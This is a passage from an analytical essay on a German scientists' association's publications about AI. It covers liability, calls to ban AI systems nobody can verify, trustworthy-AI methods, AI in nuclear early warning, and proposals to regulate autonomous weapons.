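The urn shows how early luck can become permanent. A leader keeps pulling ahead, as QWERTY did, only if its advantage grows faster than its share, for instance because typing schools stop teaching anything else.

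Link describes several ways in which digital technology reinforces itself. Employees acquire digital skills, and companies then look for people who have them. Money already spent on digital technology makes returning to paper look wasteful, and a company that digitises its orders pushes its suppliers to do the same. All this produces more data than people can analyse, so they need AI tools, which in turn give them a reason to collect more data. In his part of chapter 8, Michael Barth warns that a digital service can end suddenly, whereas a machine can run for years after its manufacturer stops supplying spare parts.

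Link also thinks that path dependence changes how people decide. In her account, people save effort by first repeating their own earlier decisions and then copying other people's, without knowing whether those were copied too. This is the most speculative part of her theory. She acknowledges that nobody has measured how strong the tendency is, and that the resulting social dynamics have been studied only in computer simulations.

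Link says that lock-in isn't always bad, because shared standards save everybody time. The theory therefore can't show which technologies people should resist. But it does support her advice to keep alternatives in use and to be suspicious of claims that there are none. For example, a hospital can give up a program if it still has people who can work without it.

### Legal persons and liability

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not take up the idea.

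Stefan Bauberger opposes it in chapter 6, first on economic grounds. Manufacturers know how they designed and trained a system, so they can judge its risks better than anyone else, even if they can't foresee everything. If the machine were liable in their place, they could keep the profits and leave society with the risks.

He also rejects the idea that machines deserve rights for their own sake. He argues that an AI system's "autonomy" only means that its behaviour is too complex to predict, whereas moral autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense means a will that gives itself its own law. He adds that intelligence can't be the basis of dignity, because people with mental disabilities would then have less dignity. His argument that consciousness is accessible only from the inside is weaker, because an outside observer then can't establish that a machine lacks it either. The case against electronic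 persons doesn't need this argument, since the objection about liability would hold even for a conscious robot if its manufacturer could shift responsibility onto it.

Christoph Spennemann's chapter on liability shows that compensation was already hard to obtain under the German law of the time. A patient injured by a surgical robot had to prove that the product was defective, although even the manufacturer might not fully understand the algorithm. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car was better off, because the owner of a car is liable without fault and must carry insurance. Spennemann sees no reason for this difference and wants the same strict liability, with compulsory insurance, for other dangerous uses such as robots in surgery and care. For less dangerous products, he would make manufacturers prove that the product was not defective.

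The EU has since moved partly in this direction. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. This helps people after an accident, but the compendium's editors want earlier intervention for systems that nobody can check.

### A ban on systems that nobody can verify

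Schmiedchen and colleagues observe that neither the users nor the programmers of an AI tool completely understand it. Companies are also unlikely to disclose the source code. Users can only feed in data and see whether the results look plausible, so nobody can be sure that the tool will do what they want in every situation. When it makes a mistake, people have to notice, limit the damage and correct the tool. The editors think people cannot correct it successfully as long as no human understands how it works.

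They conclude that if nobody can verify how a tool works and it can cause risks "unknown in likelihood, kind, and extent", its use should be prohibited until there is reliable knowledge about these risks. They also repeat several demands from the 2018 paper, including irrevocable ethical principles in every AI system and realistic tests before a product reaches the market.

The word "and" makes the rule more moderate than the reasoning behind it, because it allows a tool to remain a black box as long as people know its risks. People can learn a good deal about those risks by counting the tool's errors. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. The claim about correction is also too strong, because engineers who can't follow a system's calculations can still retrain it on the cases it got wrong and measure whether it has improved.

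Read literally, however, the rule could make a ban permanent, because some risks only become apparent in use and a ban would stop people from discovering them. Since the editors want products tested before release, they probably mean to allow supervised trials, but the rule needs an explicit exception for them. It also needs a standard for "reliable knowledge", since no trial can exclude every rare error.

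#### The radiologist

The editors' main example is a radiologist who uses AI to read scans. They accept that such tools can work faster and more precisely than people, and ask whether hospitals should have to use them and whether patients have a right to them. But the tools make mistakes, and a doctor who relies on them every day may lose the skill to notice them. The editors compare this to drivers who lose their sense of direction through heavy use of navigation systems. They ask whether it would not be necessary to prohibit AI for this purpose if a sound assessment confirmed the loss of skill.

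The example shows a weakness in Engels's proposal in chapter 14 that a human should have the final say wherever software affects people's health, freedom or life. This rule protects patients only if the human can still recognise a wrong answer.

A loss of skill alone would not justify a ban, though. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 800 out of 1,000 tumours, and 900 with an AI tool. After some years of using it, the doctor finds only 700 without it. With these invented figures, patients are still better off with the tool unless it is unavailable for more than half the scans. Hospitals therefore need to know how many tumours doctors find with the tools, and whether that number falls as the doctors' own skills decline.

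The more dangerous case is a tool that gets worse without anyone noticing, perhaps after an update or on images from a new scanner. Doctors would go on trusting it and might do worse than if it had been switched off. Hospitals can guard against this by having doctors record their own opinion before they see the tool's result, or by regularly mixing in scans with a known diagnosis. Unlike a ban, these measures would keep most of the tool's benefit.

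In radiology, measured outcomes can thus largely replace an understanding of the system, because later examinations usually reveal whether a patient had a tumour. They are a poorer substitute when a bank refuses a loan, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Applicants who want to contest a refusal also need to know the reasons for it, which the tool's average accuracy doesn't provide. The position paper's demand for comprehensible algorithms is therefore most justified for decisions like these refusals.

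### Working with the standards institute

In Europe, private standards bodies do much of the work of deciding which tests are sufficient. Eberhard Seifert describes in chapter 8 how the German Institute for Standardisation (DIN) provides the organisation while outside experts, traditionally from industry, write the standards. In principle anyone with an interest can take part, and the public can comment on drafts, but few people know how the process works. Under the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when Seifert wrote, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows the relevant European standards meets the corresponding legal requirements. An expert committee can therefore largely determine what a legal term such as "robustness" means in practice.

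The editors object that these bodies decide now what will later become routine, and that companies negotiate among themselves, avoiding an open public debate. Yet VDW lists cooperation with DIN on DIN's AI standardisation roadmap among the digitalization group's projects for 2022. The roadmap gives an overview of existing standards and recommends new ones. Its second edition had eight working groups, including a new one on "socio-technical systems".

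Taking part is reasonable when one considers a process too closed, and Seifert had suggested that the VDW could work in this field. He had also warned that broad participation can serve to legitimise decisions or put on a show. The VDW's annual report does not mention what the group's members proposed or what DIN accepted, so it is unclear from the report whether the group avoided this.

According to the same report, the members tried to spread their ideas after the English edition appeared by running an international summer school in Berlin, writing for an electronics magazine and a banking blog, and organising an event on the fourth industrial revolution with Germany's development agency. In December 2022, Frank Schmiedchen spoke to software engineers in Sindelfingen under the title "Der Mensch --- ein Auslaufmodell" ("Humans, a discontinued model"). These were all the group's own activities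 and don't show that others adopted its proposals.

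## The 2025 book on AI and the group's work on security and weapons

While the digitalization group was promoting the compendium, it also turned to security. On 30 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, it held a workshop at the VDW's annual conference in Berlin on the resilience of digital value chains, meaning their ability to keep working when a supplier, network or program fails. Barth (2022) reports in *Bericht des Workshops zur Digitalisierung* that the participants saw the main risk in the speed of digitalization, which often leaves no time to debate how far a given field should digitize.

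Julia Pohle of the WZB, a social science institute in Berlin, explained why digital sovereignty (roughly, control over the technology one depends on) is hard to define. The medical psychologist Bernhard Sabel presented his findings on fake studies produced commercially, which are a problem for anyone who assesses technology from published research. Michael Barth then introduced a paper on resilience that the group was still discussing.

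Barth concludes that society will probably have to abandon some familiar assumptions about digitalization, but he doesn't say which. The obvious candidate is the priority given to efficiency, which he describes as driving digitalization. A hospital that keeps a second supplier, or staff who can work on paper, is less efficient because it pays for a backup it rarely uses.

### A textbook with 32 authors

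The group then completed its largest project, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wir* ("Artificial Intelligence and Us"; Schmiedchen, von Gernler et al., 2026), a 559-page textbook with 32 authors. The group and invited experts worked on it for 18 months. Springer Vieweg published it on 7 October 2025, although its copyright date is 2026, and it is free to read.

The book's 28 chapters cover language models, the electricity consumption of computing centres, quantum computing, farming, software development, and love and sex with machines. Four deal with military AI and its consequences for peace. The contributors include the philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin and Carl Friedrich Gethmann, the director of a Fraunhofer research institute, three employees of the software company Xitaso, and General Rainer Simon of the Bundeswehr's cyber command. The VDW's founders had opposed nuclear arms for the Bundeswehr,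 but including one of its generals is defensible in a book that covers military AI, because the armed forces know best what they want from it.

#### The funder

The IT security company genua paid for the book, and two of the four editors, Alexander von Gernler and Martina Hafner, worked there. VDW describes the four as editors for both itself and genua. The company's managing director, Matthias Ochs, wrote one of the two forewords, and the company hosted a colloquium and gala dinner for the book in Munich.

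A security company benefits when readers worry about resilience and sovereignty, and the book has chapters on both. Any influence would more probably be on the choice of subjects and authors than on the wording, so readers could not find it by checking the chapters for mistakes. VDW does not explain in its activity report who made the final decision on these choices. A short statement of this in the book would have been an easy safeguard.

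#### The readers

According to VDW, 293,000 people downloaded the book in its first two and a half months. That would be about 4,000 people a day for a specialist textbook in German. The number probably refers to downloads rather than people, because a publisher's website can count only the files downloaded. If it counts chapters separately, someone who downloads all 28 counts 28 times, and the total could come from as few as 10,500 people. That would still be a large readership for such a book.

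Downloads also don't show what readers thought of the book. A very favourable review appeared on Axel Fersen's blog, but Fersen coordinates the group's work on AI and peace. He had also published *The Rise of Autonomous Weapons* there (Fersen, 2024). For 2026, the group planned talks, seminars and autumn schools based on the book, and the publisher planned an English edition.

### When to trust an AI system

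Ute Schmid, a computer scientist in Bamberg and a member of the group, looks for ways to work with risky systems that nobody can verify, which the compendium's editors had wanted to prohibit. *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz*, her chapter of the book (Schmid 2025), first explains why verification is so difficult. In theory, programmers can guarantee that ordinary software gives the right output for every input. People use AI for problems where such a guarantee is impossible. Chess has too many possible games to search, for example, and doctors who recognise skin cancer can't fully state the rules they follow, so a model has to learn from examples.

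Schmid distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, which people place in it. The two should match in each case, so that a doctor, for example, accepts a program's good advice and overrules its bad advice. She takes her criteria from seven requirements that an expert group drew up for the European Commission in 2019, and focuses on the four for which AI researchers have developed methods: robust performance, freedom from discrimination, explainability and human control.

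Developers test a finished model on labelled data they held back from training. For a model that detects skin cancer, precision is the share of its cancer diagnoses that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cancers that it finds. But good scores can mislead. If every picture of a cancer came from the same clinic, the model might learn to recognise the clinic's camera, and the test would not expose this because the test pictures came from that clinic too. Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" model, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its owner's posture. Models also fail on inputs unlike anything in their training data. One trained only on animals may classify a white refrigerator as a polar bear, whereas a person would realise the object was new to them.

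These failures strengthen the compendium editors' case for understanding a system instead of only counting its errors. Schmid discusses several kinds of explanation that could help. A rejected borrower might learn that the bank would have approved a loan €10,000 smaller, which is more useful than learning that it would have approved the original loan if the borrower were ten years younger. But explanations can also be wrong. A well-known method called LIME deletes parts of an image to see which deletions change the model's answer. Researchers found that the areas it marks as important vary greatly with how it groups the pixels. A convincing but false explanation may be worse than none, because it increases trust in the system without making it more trustworthy.

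Schmid wants a person to make the final decision. She acknowledges that people often trust a seemingly objective machine more than themselves, or lack the time to question it. Among other remedies, she proposes a system that runs in the background and intervenes only when its result differs from the decision a person has already entered. Doctors would keep exercising their own judgment, which would address the concern in the compendium about radiologists losing their skills. The system can't help when it makes the same mistake as the doctor, or when there is no time for a second look. Her ideal of humans and AI as equal partners is also hard to reconcile with the human's right to overrule the machine.

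Researchers developed most of these methods for systems that sort things into classes. For AI that generates text or images, Schmid sees no established way to judge the quality of the output and leaves the responsibility entirely to the user. That view is too pessimistic about programming and mathematics, where computers can check many answers, but fair for a doctor's letter or a contract summary.

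### Strong AI and regulation after seven years

The 2018 paper treated strong AI as a danger that people had to limit in advance. No chapter title in the new book mentions strong AI or superintelligence, although one chapter is about whether digital agents will replace human researchers. Another reconsiders the Asilomar principles, and a third discusses whether the EU's AI Act is a success or only looks powerful.

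In the description they published of the book, Schmiedchen and colleagues reject both "unreflective enthusiasm for technology" and "excessive government regulation" as guides to what AI should be. In 2018 the group had complained that the Asilomar principles left technology free to develop unless someone justified a restriction, so a warning about too much restriction is a clear change of tone. It is weaker evidence of a change of position, since hardly anyone favours excessive regulation and the sentence is partly advertising. But the group's publicity had a similar emphasis. By December 2025 it had produced 13 podcasts about the book, each about half an hour long, on subjects from innovation management to nuclear weapons, and none was about the three chapters on ethics and regulation.

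The book presents "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, as a promising technical approach. Schmid gives the example of a neural network that recognises windows in a picture and a second program that learns rules about their arrangement, so that it can tell a tower from a bungalow. People can read and correct these rules. This would make some systems easier to verify and weaken the case for banning them, but the network that finds the windows would be as opaque as before. Neuro-symbolic AI also would not answer the 2018 paper's objection that even a benign superintelligence would take control of human affairs away from people.

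### The 2025 conference

The VDW held its annual conference on "Peace and Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" in Berlin on 13 and 14 November 2025. The partners were the German Foundation for Peace Research, genua, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS), a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats.

VDW lists seven speakers and moderators whom the digitalization group recruited. They included General Volker Pötzsch of the defence ministry; a department head from the digital ministry; Ochs of genua; Simon Wunder of Volkswagen, who is also a member of the group; and a researcher from the Defense AI Observatory at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg. None of the seven came from a peace research institute or a campaign against autonomous weapons. The peace foundation or the other two study groups may have invited such speakers, but the digitalization group mainly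 recruited people from government, industry and defence research. Its working group on peace made three podcasts for a different audience.

### AI and nuclear weapons

One chapter of the book covers AI and nuclear weapons, a subject that Karl Hans Bläsius, an AI researcher in the group, had written about for years. *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (Bläsius and Siekmann, 2021) describes how a nuclear war could start by accident. Early-warning systems are supposed to detect incoming missiles early enough for a country to launch its own missiles before they are hit. That leaves a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. A new arms race will shorten this time, so militaries will rely more on automatic systems to assess alarms.

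Bläsius (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg*, argues that AI could not make such decisions safely however good it became. Precision and recall help to explain why. Suppose that sensors record a million suspicious events and ten are real attacks, which is far too many. A system that detects nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of the other cases would produce about 1,000 false alarms:

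9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, even though the system is right 99.9% of the time. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a model on, so the model might misjudge one as badly as the animal classifier misjudged the refrigerator.

Human officers face the same rare event and the same sensors, but they can use knowledge from outside the data. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. AI might still reduce the danger if its only task were to identify false alarms and give people more time. The risk grows when officers have two minutes to decide and their screen shows a 98% probability of attack, because few would then trust their own judgment.

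Bläsius also argues more generally that an event whose probability is permanently above zero is certain to happen, and that the only question is when. Marischka (2026) quotes this argument in *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*, a review of Bläsius's book. The argument holds if the risk stays constant. With a 1% risk of accidental war each year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 61% for 50 years and 37% for 100, and approaches zero as *n* grows.

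A yearly risk above zero does not always make the war certain in the long run. If the risk began at 1% and halved every year, it would never disappear, but the chance of the war ever happening would stay just below 2%. The corrected argument still supports his conclusion, because it shows that the risk has to keep falling. Bläsius therefore calls for cooperation and some trust between the major powers. Marischka reads the book as a warning about rearmament more than about AI itself.

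### From a declaration to a ban on swarms

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. In 2018 Bartosch and colleagues wanted to build on a proposal that France and Germany had made at the UN. It suggested a political declaration that humans should keep the final decision on lethal force, followed by a code of conduct. This was modest for a group that wanted binding law for AI in general, since neither the declaration nor the code would have been legally binding.

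The compendium has a chapter on these weapons by Götz Neuneck. In its closing part, Schmiedchen and colleagues go much further than the 2018 paper and demand a ban on armed drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. The comparison has some merit because one person can fire only a few rifles, while a few people could launch 10,000 drones that each find their own victim. The number of deaths would then depend on how many drones they could afford.

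However, "drone swarm" does not work well as a legal category. In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons of comparable destructive effect. Ten drones attacking a column of tanks do not have a comparable effect, so a ban would need a threshold, and an army could stay just below it or combine several smaller swarms. Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would not in itself prohibit them either, since chemical and biological weapons are banned by separate treaties and the nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. The demand also leaves out autonomous weapons that are not swarms, such as a single missile that chooses its own target, and includes swarms that are not autonomous because an operator approves every attack.

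#### The military case

KAS published a contribution arguing that the Bundeswehr should continue to use autonomy in weapons, as it already does in Patriot air defence and on its frigates. The case is strongest for this kind of defence, because the target is a missile rather than a person and a crew may have only seconds to react. A system that had to wait for approval before each shot could fail against a large attack. Autonomy is also useful in attack, because a drone that can find its target alone still works after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

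*Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* (Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues, 2026), also published by KAS, adds an argument about deterrence. It identifies considerable gaps in the Bundeswehr's abilities on the digital battlefield and calls for the Bundeswehr to develop AI with industry so that it can deter an attack and fight a modern war if deterrence fails. This is a serious argument against Germany renouncing such weapons alone, but a weaker one against an international ban, which would also bind the opponent if states could verify it. Verification is the main difficulty, because a software change that inspectors cannot see from outside can make a remote-controlled drone autonomous.

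The KAS contribution also warns of serious ethical, legal and security risks if autonomy spreads through many kinds of weapons without rules. One risk is a gap in responsibility when something goes wrong, and Fersen asks whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the military would be to blame. He also takes up the political scientist Frank Sauer's warning of a "flash war", similar to the stock market crashes in which trading algorithms react to each other within fractions of a second. Speed makes autonomy useful against missiles, but it could also let two autonomous defences escalate before anyone understood what had started the fighting.

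A rule that separated these uses would be easier to defend than a ban on swarms. It could allow autonomous defence against missiles and other unmanned objects, and prohibit weapons that pick out people as targets without a human decision. States would first have to agree on what "autonomous" means. According to Fersen, China applies the term only to systems that make strategic or tactical decisions independently, and the German government applies it only to weapons entirely beyond human control. A ban based on either definition would hardly affect the weapons that armies use now.

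#### The UN talks

According to the KAS contribution, the international debate about the risks of unregulated autonomous weapons, at the UN and elsewhere, has lasted well over ten years. In Geneva, an expert group under the UN's convention on conventional weapons received a mandate to formulate elements of an international instrument, which leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The United States has preferred nonbinding commitments, and according to Fersen, countries that have or are developing autonomous weapons are unwilling to give them up.

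This open-ended mandate is closer to the declaration that France and Germany had proposed before the 2018 paper than to the ban in the compendium. The expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others support. Until they agree, states may keep developing these weapons within existing law, and those who want limits still have to persuade the others, as they did in the Asilomar vote that the VDW group criticised.
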